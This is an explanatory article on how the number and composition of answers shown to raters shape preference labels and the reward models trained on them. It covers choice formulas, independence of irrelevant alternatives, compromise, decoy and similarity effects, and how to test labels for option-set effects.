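# How the set of options shown to raters affects preference labels for reward models

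## From raters' choices to a reward model

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score for how good the answer is. Chatbot developers build reward models because nobody has written a formula for a good answer, but most people can say which of two answers they like better. Developers collect many such choices and fit a model whose scores agree with them. This is part of a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the method into three steps: train a language model that can follow users' questions, collect preference data and train a reward model on them, then optimize the language model against the reward model's scores.

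The rater is the person or AI system that chooses among answers (an AI judge, if it is a language model), and the option set is the group of answers the rater sees together. If the designer replaces one answer or adds another, the rater may choose differently, even though the other answers stay the same. A standard reward model doesn't take the option set as input, so any such influence ends up in its scores.

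### One prompt, from sampling to score

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the prompt "I'm struggling with a loss". Some users want a reply that draws on their faith, and others want a secular one.

The designer first needs candidate answers. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) began by drawing four from a single language model. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) mixed summaries of Reddit posts from the current model and its starting version with human-written summaries and other baselines. In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) picked four models at random from a pool of 17 for each prompt. If none of the sampled answers to the prompt about loss mentions faith, no rater can choose a faith-based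 answer, and the labels won't show how many people wanted one.

Suppose a rater sees three answers: A is secular and practical, B is religious, and C is a one-line condolence. The rater clicks on A. This is a top-choice label, and it contains two comparisons, A over B and A over C. It doesn't show whether the rater preferred B to C. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) makes the same point about Community Alignment, a dataset released by Zhang and colleagues, where users marked only the best of four answers, so nobody can recover the order of the other three. If the rater had ordered all three answers, the label would be a full ranking. A full ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 comparisons, which is 6 for four answers and 36 for nine, while a top choice from nine contains 8.

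Some rating forms let raters do more than choose one option. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents on people's comparisons of short video clips. Raters could also call two clips equally good, which the researchers counted as half a win for each, or say they could not compare them, in which case the researchers dropped the pair.

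Whatever the form, the winning answer is better only "relative to the alternatives shown", as Lambert puts it in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his book. It may not be a good answer, since a rater may have to choose among answers that are all wrong.

The label is then used to train the reward model, which is usually a language model with its final layer replaced by one that outputs a number. Training raises the score of the preferred answer relative to the rejected ones. After that, the model scores one answer at a time. Meta's paper *Llama 2* (2023) states that at inference the reward models can score a single output without access to the answer it was compared with. Training therefore turns a rater's choice among A, B and C into a score for A alone.

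Developers use the scores in two ways. One is to train the policy, which is the term in reinforcement learning for the model that produces the answers. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Ziegler and colleagues and Stiennon and colleagues both subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

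```
R(x, y) = s(x, y) − β · log[ π(y|x) / π0(y|x) ]
```

Here s(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives to that answer, π0 is the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is partly meant to keep the policy near text on which the scores are still valid.

The other use is best-of-n selection, which means generating n answers to a prompt and keeping the one with the highest score. Cui and colleagues tested their reward model this way. For *Llama 2*, Meta also fine-tuned the chatbot on the highest-scoring answers, which is called rejection sampling. Best-of-n selection again compares answers within a set, but no rater has seen that set, and it may be much larger than any the raters saw. For example, Meta plotted the highest reward among up to 100 samples, using a reward model fitted to choices between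 two.

### The choice formulas

To get from choices to scores, developers need a rule that links the two. The standard one for pairs is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the log-odds that one answer beats another equal the difference of their scores:

```
P(A beats B) = exp(s(A)) / [ exp(s(A)) + exp(s(B)) ] = σ( s(A) − s(B) )
```

The function σ is the logistic curve, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches 1 as the gap grows. Training adjusts the scores to minimize −log P over all recorded choices.

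The rule gives probabilities because raters don't always make the same choice. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of answers again after three days, and in 68.0% of 75 comparisons they preferred the same answer as before. The sample is small, but a rule in which the better answer always wins could not describe these results. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) derive the Bradley-Terry formula from one possible explanation of such variation, in which the rater perceives each answer's true score plus a random error and picks the answer with the larger sum. The formula follows exactly if the errors are independent draws from the standard Gumbel distribution, which is skewed. Christiano and colleagues found the formula too optimistic when the scores are far apart, since people make mistakes even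 when the gap is obvious, so they assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random.

For a top choice from K answers, the same assumption about errors yields the softmax formula:

```
P(A is the top choice) = exp(s(A)) / [ exp(s(1)) + exp(s(2)) + … + exp(s(K)) ]
```

Ziegler and colleagues trained on the logarithm of this quantity with K = 4 (their printed loss lacks the minus sign that a quantity to be minimized needs). For rankings there is the Plackett-Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of softmax choices: pick the best answer, remove it, pick the best of what remains, and so on. With three answers it reads:

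```
P(A, then B, then C) =
      exp(s(A)) / [ exp(s(A)) + exp(s(B)) + exp(s(C)) ]
    × exp(s(B)) / [ exp(s(B)) + exp(s(C)) ]
```

Suppose A, B and C have scores of 1.386, 0.693 and 0, the natural logarithms of 4, 2 and 1. The exponentials are then whole numbers, which makes the probabilities easy to check.

| Option set | A chosen | B chosen | C chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 4/6 = 0.667 | 2/6 = 0.333 | |
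| A, C | 4/5 = 0.800 | | 1/5 = 0.200 |
| B, C | | 2/3 = 0.667 | 1/3 = 0.333 |
| A, B, C | 4/7 = 0.571 | 2/7 = 0.286 | 1/7 = 0.143 |

The ranking A, B, C has probability 4/7 × 2/3 = 0.381, and the reverse ranking C, B, A has probability 1/7 × 2/6 = 0.048. The three rankings that put A above B have a total probability of 0.667, the same as the probability of choosing A when only A and B are shown, so under these formulas pairs, top choices and rankings all measure the same set of scores.

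Adding 10 to all three scores would not change the table, because only the differences between scores matter. A score therefore has no meaning on its own until someone fixes a zero point. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0.

### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

A is twice as likely as B in the first row of the table (4/6 against 2/6) and twice as likely in the last (4/7 against 2/7). C takes choices from both in proportion and leaves the odds between them alone. This property is independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA): the odds between two options do not change when other options come or go. In symbols, for any option set S that contains both A and B,

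```
P(A chosen from S) / P(B chosen from S) = exp( s(A) − s(B) )
```

and nothing on the right-hand side refers to S. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce stated the property as an axiom in 1959. The implication also runs the other way: if every option has some chance of being the choice and IIA holds, then the probabilities must be a softmax of some set of scores. Anyone who fits a softmax, a Plackett-Luce model or a single Bradley-Terry score per answer has therefore accepted IIA.

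In the textbook counterexample to IIA, half the commuters in a town drive to work and half take the red bus. The bus company then adds a blue bus with the same route, timetable and fare. Under IIA, the odds between car and red bus must stay at one to one. Commuters don't care about a bus's colour, so the odds between red and blue are also one to one, and each option must get a third of the commuters. A third of the drivers would therefore have to switch to a bus just because a second colour was available. More plausibly, half the commuters would still drive and a quarter would take each bus.

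| Option | Two options | Three options under IIA | Three options in a plausible population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Red bus | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Blue bus | | 1/3 | 1/4 |

The problem is the assumption that the errors are independent. If each bus gets its own random draw, a second bus gives bus travel another chance to be chosen. Real commuters who dislike buses dislike both of them, so the two errors are correlated and the second draw doesn't make bus travel more likely to be chosen.

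No commuter in this example is irrational, or even inconsistent. Each has a fixed order of preference, and IIA fails only for the town as a whole, because the commuters differ. The same can happen with the prompt about loss. Let half the raters want a secular answer and half a religious one, and let the option set contain one secular answer and two religious ones that are near-copies, meaning answers so alike that raters hardly care which of them wins. The secular answer gets half of the top choices and each religious answer a quarter. A softmax fitted to those shares puts the secular answer 0.69 points above either rival and predicts that it would win two thirds of head-to-head comparisons, when it would in fact win half. (Individual choosers can break IIA as well, for instance through the compromise, attraction and similarity effects known from consumer research.)

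This arithmetic doesn't show how often raters see near-copies, but there is some reason to think they see them often. Ziegler and colleagues noted that pairs of similar outputs played a large role in their training, since the answers came from a single policy. Zhang and colleagues sampled answers from 21 language models and used an AI judge to classify the values expressed in them. In 60 to 80% of cases, a set of four answers from one model contained none that leaned towards traditional values, or none that leaned towards survival values, the World Values Survey literature's term for an emphasis on economic and physical security. Answers that share an outlook can still differ in ways that raters care about, so the figure is only suggestive.

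Developers who collect only pairs still assume IIA when they use scores fitted to those pairs to pick a winner from a larger set. Within a single pair, there is no third option to affect the choice, so any choice probabilities are consistent with IIA.

### What raters have been shown

Published studies have given raters sets of two to nine answers. One of the largest sets comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

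| Work | Raters | Options shown together | What the rater records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | People | 2 video clips of 1 to 2 seconds | The better clip, "equally good" or "cannot compare" |
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | People | 4 text continuations or summaries | The best one |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | People | 2 summaries | The better one |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022 | People | 4 to 9 answers | A ranking |
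| *Llama 2*, 2023 | People | 2 answers | The better one, plus one of four strengths from "significantly better" to "negligibly better / unsure" |
| Cui and colleagues, 2023 | AI judge (GPT-4) | 4 answers | A score from 1 to 5 for each answer on each of four aspects |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | People | 4 answers | The best one |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 2026 | People | 2 answers | One of five points, from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better" |

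The rows up to 2023 show where the present formulas and habits come from, but the models in them are long out of date. The last two rows are research datasets. Community Alignment has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 raters, and *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* has 821 usable judgments from 87 participants. Neither dataset shows what the leading companies do today. Lambert considers collection one of the most opaque parts of the process, and as of 2026 he knows of no open model whose makers released all their human preference data along with the methods used to collect it. Zhang and colleagues put the usual maximum at four candidates.

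In these papers, the only stated reason for showing people more than two answers at once is to save labour. Ziegler and colleagues showed four so that a rater would read the prompt only once for all four, and OpenAI's team had its raters rank between four and nine to speed up collection. Neither reason concerns how a larger set affects what raters prefer. Cui and colleagues used GPT-4 as the rater and had it score four answers together to make its scores less random and more consistent between runs.

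### Four decisions

Anyone who designs a labelling task settles four matters, whether or not they treat them as decisions.

1. **Number.** How many answers does the rater see at once?
2. **Composition.** Which answers go in? For the first turn of each Community Alignment conversation, Zhang and colleagues combined three answers that a model had written to differ from one another with one default answer from Meta's Llama. Four independent samples from the same model would have made a different set of the same size.
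3. **Response form.** What can the rater say about the answers? A rater who finds two answers equally good can say so on the form in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, but must name a winner on the one that Meta used for *Llama 2*.
4. **Loss.** How does the label enter training? The top choice from four can go in as one softmax term, as Ziegler and colleagues had it, or as three separate Bradley-Terry comparisons between the winner and each of the others. The raters' clicks are the same in both cases, but the fitted scores can differ.

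## Compromise, decoy and similarity effects in human choice

The red and blue bus example shows how IIA can fail even when every commuter is consistent. Since the 1970s, psychologists and consumer researchers have collected many cases in which adding an option changes how people choose between the others. Three of these patterns have names: the similarity effect, the attraction (or decoy) effect and the compromise effect. Almost all the evidence comes from people choosing among products, gambles or shapes, and in most experiments each option is just a pair of numbers.

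### One pair of answers and three additions

Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt. One answer, Short, has 60 words and makes 3 useful points. Another, Full, has 240 words and makes 8. Raters like both brevity and detail, and neither answer is better on both. Of 100 raters who see only this pair, 50 choose each. (These numbers, and all the others in this example, are invented.)

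The designer can now add a third answer. Exhaustive has 700 words and 14 points, so adding it makes Full the middle option in both length and detail. Padded has 320 words and 7 points, so it is longer and less informative than Full. Full therefore dominates Padded, meaning it is at least as good on every quality and better on at least one. Short doesn't dominate Padded, because Padded has more detail. Reworded is a near-copy of Full, with 245 words and the same 8 points.

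| Answers shown | Short | Full | Added answer | Full's relative share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, Full | 50 | 50 | | 50% |
| Short, Full, Exhaustive (compromise effect) | 32 | 50 | 18 | 61% |
| Short, Full, Padded (attraction effect) | 42 | 56 | 2 | 57% |
| Short, Full, Reworded (similarity effect) | 48 | 26 | 26 | 35% |

The last column leaves out the raters who chose the added answer. Simonson and Tversky (1992), in *Choice in Context*, use this measure in their experiments on consumers. For options x and y and an added option z, it is

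```
relative share of y = P(y from {x, y, z}) / [ P(x from {x, y, z}) + P(y from {x, y, z}) ]
```

Under independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), the relative share would stay at 50% in every row. Instead, Full's share relative to Short rises when Exhaustive or Padded is added to the set and falls when Reworded is added.

Only adding Padded raises Full's absolute share, from 50 to 56. This violates regularity, the condition that adding an option can never make an existing option more likely to be chosen. Regularity is weaker than IIA, and the softmax formula and most other models of choice satisfy it. A compromise effect doesn't have to violate regularity, because the new extreme option takes some choices, so the middle option can gain relative to its old rival without its own share rising.

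The similarity and compromise effects can work against each other. Exhaustive resembles Full more than it resembles Short, so the similarity effect alone would lead Exhaustive to take more choices from Full than from Short. Experimenters who want to see a compromise effect therefore tend to put the new option some distance from the middle one.

### The founding experiments

The best-known explanation of the similarity effect is Tversky's 1972 model, elimination by aspects. The chooser picks a feature, with more important features more likely to be picked, discards every option that lacks it, and repeats this until one option is left. A rater who starts from "quick to read" picks Short at once. A rater who starts from "covers everything" discards Short and still has to choose between Full and Reworded, so the near-copy takes its choices from Full. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982) write in *Adding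 Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* that marketing managers already applied the same principle, designing new products to be unlike the firm's existing ones to avoid taking sales from them.

The results of Simonson and Tversky's petrol test fit this pattern. Of 52 people choosing between 90-octane petrol at $1.14 a gallon and 93-octane at $1.21, 67% took the 90-octane. When another 52 people could also choose 87-octane at $1.01, 48% took the 87-octane, 23% the 90-octane and 29% the 93-octane. The 87-octane took nearly all its share from the 90-octane, the grade closer to it. But adding the 87-octane also made the 90-octane look like a bad deal, because the step from 87 to 90 octane costs 13 cents and the step from 90 to 93 only 7, so this is not a clean test of similarity. Simonson and Tversky attribute the result mainly to that price comparison and accept that similarity may have contributed.

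Huber, Payne and Puto discovered the attraction effect, in which adding a decoy makes people more likely to choose the option that dominates it. They gave 153 business students choices in six categories, with each option described by two numbers. One beer cost $1.80 a six-pack and had a quality rating of 50, while its competitor cost $2.60 and had a rating of 70. A decoy for the cheaper beer also cost $1.80 but had a rating of only 40. Among cars, 44% of students chose one of the two options when there was no decoy, and 66% chose it when a decoy it dominated was included. Over all categories, the average gain was about 9 percentage points, and the share rose in 18 of 24 comparisons. The gain was 13 points when the decoy matched the favoured option on its strong quality and was worse on its weak one, like the $1.80 beer with a rating of 40, but only 4 points when the decoy matched it on the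 weak quality and was worse on the strong one.

Ninety-three of the students chose again two weeks later without the decoys. In this group, the favoured options got 56% of choices with the decoy present and 53% without it, a much smaller difference. Huber and colleagues think many students repeated their earlier choice. Only about 2% of choices went to the decoys, so a designer who looked only at the winning options would have had little reason to suspect that the decoys affected the results.

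*Choice Based on Reasons* (Simonson, 1989) introduced the compromise effect. In the study, 372 students chose among products in several categories, with each product described by two numbers. An option's share was about 17.5 percentage points higher on average when it was in the middle of the set, and the difference was statistically significant in 9 of 11 cases. In one category, students chose between a calculator battery with an expected life of 12 hours and a 2% chance of corrosion, and one with a 14-hour life and a 4% chance. Some of them also saw a third battery that was out of stock. The 14-hour battery's share was 34% when the third was a 10-hour battery with no corrosion risk, and 60% when it was a 16-hour battery with a 6% risk. Both groups chose between the same two batteries, so the unavailable one can't have taken choices from either.

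Simonson and Tversky used more realistic material: pictures and descriptions of Minolta cameras from a shopping catalogue. Of 106 people who saw a camera at $169.99 and one at $239.99, half chose each. When another 115 people also saw one at $469.99, 22% chose the cheapest camera, 57% the middle one and 21% the most expensive. Among those who chose one of the two cheaper cameras, the share choosing the $239.99 one rose from 50% to 72%.

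The effect can also be lopsided. When people chose between an Emerson cassette player at $39.99 and a Sony at $149.99, they split 51% to 49%. With a mid-priced Sony also in the set, only 9% chose the Emerson, while 48% chose the mid-priced Sony and 43% the expensive one. People avoided the lowest quality but not the highest price, a pattern Simonson and Tversky call polarization. If raters respond to detail as these people did to quality, and to length as they did to price, adding a medium-length answer could greatly reduce the share who prefer the short answer and barely change the share who prefer the long one.

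### Why an extra option moves choices

There are at least four explanations, and they differ in what they imply for paid raters. Unlike a shopper, a paid rater judges an answer meant for somebody else, has written guidelines on what counts as good, and may have a supervisor check the label.

Simonson's explanation is that people who can't decide look for a reason they could defend. One such reason is that Full is better than Padded on both counts, which is true however much weight one gives to brevity. Another is that an option is the middle one. To test this, he told some students that their classmates would evaluate their choices and might ask for justifications, and promised the rest confidentiality. The attraction effect was about 17 points larger among those who expected an evaluation. The compromise effect was only 2.6 points larger, which was not significant, although an earlier pilot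 with 147 students had found a significant difference. In a separate study, 100 students predicted how others would react to particular choices. They expected the choice of a dominating option to be easier to justify and less likely to draw criticism. They also expected a compromise to draw less criticism, but not to be easier to justify, and some described people who always pick the middle as "wishy washy".

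A rater whose labels are audited is roughly in the position of the students who expected an evaluation. However, Simonson also argues that dominance matters less when choosers know what their evaluators prefer, and the main purpose of guidelines is to tell raters what evaluators prefer. If so, the attraction effect should shrink when guidelines specify how much detail a practical question deserves, and grow when raters are audited but the guidelines don't specify this. What choosers think the evaluator likes can also matter more than the decoy. When the more expensive, higher-quality beer was the dominating option, its share was 87% among students who expected an evaluation and 67% among the others. When the cheap beer was the dominating option, its shares were 44% and 42%. Raters might similarly favour whichever answer looks more thorough if they think a supervisor will approve.

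Simonson and Tversky explain the compromise effect by loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains of the same size. They treat an option's disadvantages relative to the other options in the set as losses. Suppose Short, Full and Exhaustive are spaced one step apart on both brevity and detail, and each step of advantage counts +1 and each step of disadvantage −2 (weights chosen for illustration). When only Short and Full are shown, both score 1 − 2 = −1. When all three are shown, Short is one step briefer than Full and two steps briefer than Exhaustive, and less detailed by the same amounts, so it scores 3 − 6 = −3. Exhaustive also scores −3. Full is one step ahead and one step behind in each comparison, so it scores highest, at 2 − 4 = −2.

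This calculation doesn't depend on who is watching, so audits shouldn't matter. Guidelines should matter if they change the weights. A rater told to ignore length would no longer count a lack of brevity as a loss but would still count missing detail, which would produce polarization against Short. It is less clear that people feel such losses when choosing for someone else, since the participants in these experiments were choosing for themselves.

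Another possible explanation is that people learn something from the set of options. A shopper who knows nothing about cameras may reasonably conclude from three prices that the middle one is normal. Simonson and Tversky tested this by having people look through five cameras before choosing, so that everyone knew the same range, and the compromise effect remained. In a similar test with microwave ovens, people first examined five ovens, and adding a Panasonic with a small discount still raised the share choosing a Panasonic with a larger discount from 43% to 60%. Inference therefore can't be the whole explanation, at least for these products. It may still matter for a rater who doesn't know how long an answer about wine stains should be. If it does, worked examples of good answers and experience with the task should both reduce the effect.

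Earlier option sets can also influence choices. Simonson and Tversky's participants first made choices in which giving up a coupon for books or discs brought $5 for some and $15 for others. Everyone then chose between gifts that combined cash with coupons, where giving up a coupon brought $10. The gift with more cash got 73% of choices in the $5 group and 47% in the $15 group, although the earlier offers carried no information about what a coupon was worth to the person choosing. Raters label many prompts in a row, so a run of very long answers could affect how they judge the next set.

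The last explanation, from the bus example, is that people differ. This accounts for the similarity effect but not the other two. If each rater has a fixed ranking of all the answers, adding Padded can only draw choices away from Short and Full, because no one has a reason to move from Short to Full. Differences between people therefore can't raise Full's share from 50 to 56. Nor can they easily produce a compromise effect. The raters who like Exhaustive best mostly want detail, so they would have chosen Full over Short. When Exhaustive becomes available, they switch to it, and Full's share relative to Short should fall. With the cameras, the middle option's relative share rose instead, which Simonson and Tversky take as evidence against fixed rankings.

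The similarity effect doesn't come from mistakes, so it doesn't go away when paid raters work more carefully. Guidelines help only if they make raters agree on how to make the trade-off.

### The dispute over the attraction effect

By 2014 researchers had published dozens of demonstrations of the attraction effect, and popular books described it as a reliable way to steer customers. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) argued in *The Limits of Attraction* that it mostly disappears once the options are more than tables of numbers. They ran 19 studies in which people tasted drinks, looked at photographs of hotel rooms or chose among films and sweets. The decoy did not produce a significant gain for the option it resembled in any of these studies. They also tried to reproduce all five studies they knew of that reported the effect with realistic material, two of them by Simonson and Tversky, and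 failed every time.

The cleanest evidence is from experiments that changed only how people saw the options. In one, 791 people chose between a 73% chance of winning $12 and a 28% chance of winning $33. Adding a decoy, a 28% chance of winning $30, raised the share of the $33 gamble from 21% to 37% when the probabilities were printed as numbers, but only from 34% to 35% when they were drawn as shaded parts of a wheel. The result was similar for televisions. A decoy raised the target's share from 33% to 57% when picture quality was given as a rating, and lowered it from 53% to 35% when people saw sample images, though the fall was only marginally significant. A repeat with about 4,000 web users confirmed the effect for ratings, after a correction for random clicking, but found no effect in either direction for images.

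Frederick and colleagues found a significant attraction effect in four of the five studies where the options were purely numerical, in two of the five where a picture or a description accompanied the numbers, and in none of the remaining 27. One of their failed attempts is especially relevant to chatbot answers. Other researchers had earlier found an attraction effect using numbers with verbal descriptions of quality. Frederick and colleagues reproduced the effect with the same material, but it disappeared when they removed the numbers and left only the words.

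Some of their decoys made people less likely to choose the option the decoy resembled. After people had also tasted a watered-down grape drink, the share choosing the normal grape drink fell from 53% to 39%, just short of statistical significance. Adding an unappealingly named spring water significantly reduced the share choosing the similar Volvic, from 70% to 52%. The researchers call this a repulsion effect and suggest that the bad qualities of one option may make similar options seem worse.

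Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn also reported trouble obtaining the effect in 2014. Huber, Payne and Puto replied that failures are to be expected in some conditions, such as when people don't notice the dominance or already have a firm preference between the two main options. Their original paper had similarly predicted that dominance would matter less with more options or more qualities per option, because it would be harder to recognize. On this account, the effect is real and remains a problem for models that assume regularity, but it is unclear whether a decoy matters in ordinary tasks, where people may well miss the dominance or already have a firm preference.

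Later experiments suggest that the boundary Frederick and colleagues proposed is slightly wrong. In *Preferential Attraction Effects with Visual Stimuli*, Brendl and colleagues (2023) distinguished visual qualities that have a magnitude, such as the volume of a bottle, from those that don't, such as its colour. They found robust attraction effects for magnitudes in more than 4,800 participants, even though the options were visual. The effect reversed for qualities like colour, which they tested on about 6,000 adults. These results suggest that the attraction effect depends on whether people can see how much better one option is than another.

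In *The Effect of Preference Learning on Context Effects in Multi-alternative, Multi-attribute Choice*, Liu and Trueblood recruited Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, who resemble paid raters more closely than students do. The workers chose among counting jobs that differed in difficulty and length, and in some blocks they then had to do the job they had chosen. Both the attraction and the compromise effect were reversed: adding an option made workers less likely to choose the option it was expected to favor. The option set still affected choices after workers had done the jobs. Liu and Trueblood had not expected the reversal, but they describe it as quite robust after a third experiment with consumer goods and gambles. However, their workers were choosing tasks for themselves, not judging text for someone else.

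*Pair-wise Comparison Difficulty Mediates the Attraction Effect*, a manuscript submitted in 2025, offers a way to reconcile the results by proposing that the effect needs a decoy that is easy to compare with the target and hard to compare with the competitor. If people can easily see that the competitor is also better than the decoy, the target has no advantage. The supporting evidence is mixed. Earlier work had found a reversed effect when people picked the largest of three rectangles, but the manuscript's version of that task, with 38 volunteers, found no overall effect in either direction. The manuscript reports a strong attraction effect with irregular shapes that made the competitor and the decoy hard to compare.

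### When the options are long texts

No published experiment appears to have tested whether adding a compromise option or a decoy changes how human raters compare chatbot answers. Researchers have looked for such effects in AI judges and in public votes on chatbots, but neither involves paid raters following guidelines. Any estimate for human raters is therefore extrapolated from studies of how people choose among products, gambles and shapes.

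The attraction effect is the hardest of the three to extrapolate. A rater who reads Full and Padded sees no scores for brevity and detail, and can't work out how many useful points each extra word adds. Answers also differ in accuracy, tone and layout, so one answer may rarely be clearly dominated by another. If Padded opened with a friendlier sentence, for example, some raters would no longer consider it worse in every way. The failure of the words-only experiment is another reason to be cautious about extrapolating the effect.

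Sampling several answers from one model can still produce an obvious decoy. Suppose two answers are nearly identical, but one recommends hot water, which can set the stain. Raters can compare these two easily, but comparing the faulty one with Short is harder because they have to weigh an error against missing detail. According to the 2025 manuscript, this arrangement should produce attraction. But the error could also make raters distrust the similar correct answer, much as the diluted drink seems to have put people off the normal one. Both outcomes are plausible, and they would bias the reward model in opposite directions.

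A compromise effect seems more likely to carry over, because raters can see length without reading the answers, and length is a magnitude in Brendl's sense. If the answers are 60, 240 and 700 words long, raters can tell which is in the middle. Frederick and colleagues' objections were about the attraction effect, and the camera experiment used pictures and catalogue descriptions. However, Liu and Trueblood's reversal included the compromise effect, and the jobs in their study also differed in plain magnitudes. Guidelines with a clear rule on length would probably weaken the effect in either direction.

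The similarity effect requires only that two answers be near-copies and that raters differ in the kind of answer they want, as with the secular and religious replies to the prompt about loss. Because it doesn't depend on numbers or visible dominance, the argument that it applies to chatbot answers needs fewer assumptions. There is no direct experiment on chatbot answers here either.

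## Testing labels for option-set effects, and what tests have found

A developer can test whether option sets affect its labels by showing some raters a pair of answers and other raters the same pair plus a third. Researchers have run versions of this test on AI judges. For human raters, they have only looked for signs of the same effects in votes and ratings collected for other purposes.

### A direct test

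In the wine stain example, the developer might want to know how adding Reworded, the near-copy of Full, changes raters' choice between the answers Short and Full.

1. Write down beforehand which way the third answer should move the odds. A near-copy of Full should lower Full's share relative to Short, while a decoy such as Padded should raise it. If the developer mixes both kinds of addition and averages the results, the two effects can cancel.
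2. For each prompt, assign raters at random to see either the pair or the set of three. A person shouldn't see both, because people may repeat an earlier choice, as Huber suspected of his students. An AI judge can answer both versions if each call starts afresh.
3. Balance the order. In Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), *Who Judges Matters*, four families of open-weight language models judged pairs of answers in both orders, and 55.4% of the verdicts reversed when the order changed. Even random guessing would reverse only half of them. Three answers have six possible orders, but ABC, BCA and CAB are enough to put each answer in each position once.
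4. Ask some identical questions twice. If a rater picks Full with probability p each time, two identical questions get different answers with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 18% when p is 0.9. A count of reversed choices therefore means little without the same count for exact repeats.
5. Add a placebo group, whose third answer resembles neither Short nor Full.

The test needs a placebo because adding a third answer can change the odds between the first two without changing anyone's preferences. Suppose 80% of attentive raters prefer Full to Short, and a tenth of all raters click at random. When raters see only these two answers, Full gets 77% and Short 23%, a ratio of 3.3. If the developer adds an answer that no attentive rater would choose, Full gets 75.3% and Short 21.3%, and the ratio rises to 3.5. Comparing a set of three that includes the near-copy with one that includes the placebo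 instead avoids most of this problem, provided the placebo is about as good as the near-copy. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) matched their placebos for strength in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*.

The result is a difference in log-odds:

```
shift = log[ P(Full) / P(Short) ] with the third answer
      − log[ P(Full) / P(Short) ] without it, or with the placebo
```

Under IIA the shift is zero. In the invented numbers used earlier, Short and Full started with equal shares, so the shift is log(26/48) = −0.61 for Reworded and log(56/42) = +0.29 for Padded.

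The developer should calculate the shift within each prompt before averaging. Suppose one model writes a detailed answer and a near-copy of it for each of two prompts, and another model writes the short answers. The detailed answers are strong on the first prompt and weak on the second.

| | Pair: detailed, short | Set of three: detailed, short, near-copy |
|---|---|---|
| First prompt | 80%, 20% | 44%, 11%, 44% |
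| Second prompt | 20%, 80% | 17%, 67%, 17% |
| Both prompts pooled | 50%, 50% | 31%, 39%, 31% |

IIA holds exactly for each prompt, because the odds are 4:1 in the first row and 1:4 in the second with or without the near-copy. But adding the near-copy changes the pooled odds from 1:1 to about 0.8:1. A reward model scores an answer to a particular prompt, so only a shift in the odds within prompts contradicts its assumptions.

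### How many choices the test needs

Suppose half the raters who see the pair choose Full, and the developer wants to detect a rise to 55%. The usual standard is 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the 5% level if the rise is real. The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of usable choices in each group, where a usable choice is one for Short or Full:

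```
n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2) ] / (p2 − p1)²
  ≈ 7.85 × (0.2500 + 0.2475) / 0.0025
  ≈ 1,560
```

If the third answer takes a fifth of the choices, the group that sees it must make about 1,560/0.8 = 1,950 choices to leave 1,560 usable ones. The number of choices needed rises quickly as the effect gets smaller.

| Full's relative share rises from 50% to | Shift in log-odds | Usable choices per group | Total choices in a group where the third answer takes a fifth |
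|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 385 | 480 |
| 55% | 0.20 | 1,560 | 1,950 |
| 52.5% | 0.10 | 6,270 | 7,840 |
| 50.75% | 0.03 | 70,000 | 87,000 |

These numbers assume that raters are split fairly evenly between the two options. If 90% of raters already prefer Full, the same shift of 0.20 in log-odds raises its share only to 91.7%, and detecting it takes about 4,700 usable choices per group. A developer with a limited budget should therefore test pairs that split raters fairly evenly, though the result then applies only to such pairs.

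The formula also assumes that choices are independent, but choices made by the same rater or about the same prompt tend to be alike. If each rater is assigned to a single group and makes m choices with a correlation of r between them, the usual correction multiplies the required sample size by 1 + (m − 1)r. With 20 choices per rater and a correlation of 0.05, the required sample nearly doubles.

A test for any violation of IIA, rather than for the effect of adding a particular option, needs even more data. Bakshi and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Seshadri and Ugander that these general tests require very large samples.

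### Votes between two answers

The largest body of human evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models, and vote for the better one or call a tie. Bakshi and colleagues analysed 1.8 million of these votes on 129 models, cast between April 2023 and August 2024.

Arena shows raters only two answers at a time, so its votes can't be used to measure how a third would affect their choices. They do allow a test of another consequence of giving each model a single Bradley-Terry score, which is that odds multiply along a chain. If model A beats B at odds of 2 to 1, and B beats C at 2 to 1, then the scores imply that A beats C at 4 to 1.

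Near-copies are likely to break this rule. Raters may disagree about whether Short or Full is better because they weigh brevity and detail differently. But if two detailed answers differ only in that one recommends hot water for the stain, nearly all raters who notice will choose the other. The vote between the near-copies can therefore be lopsided even when both do about equally well against Short.

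To measure this, the researchers added a multiplier k to the Bradley-Terry formula:

```
log-odds that i beats j = k × ( s(i) − s(j) )
```

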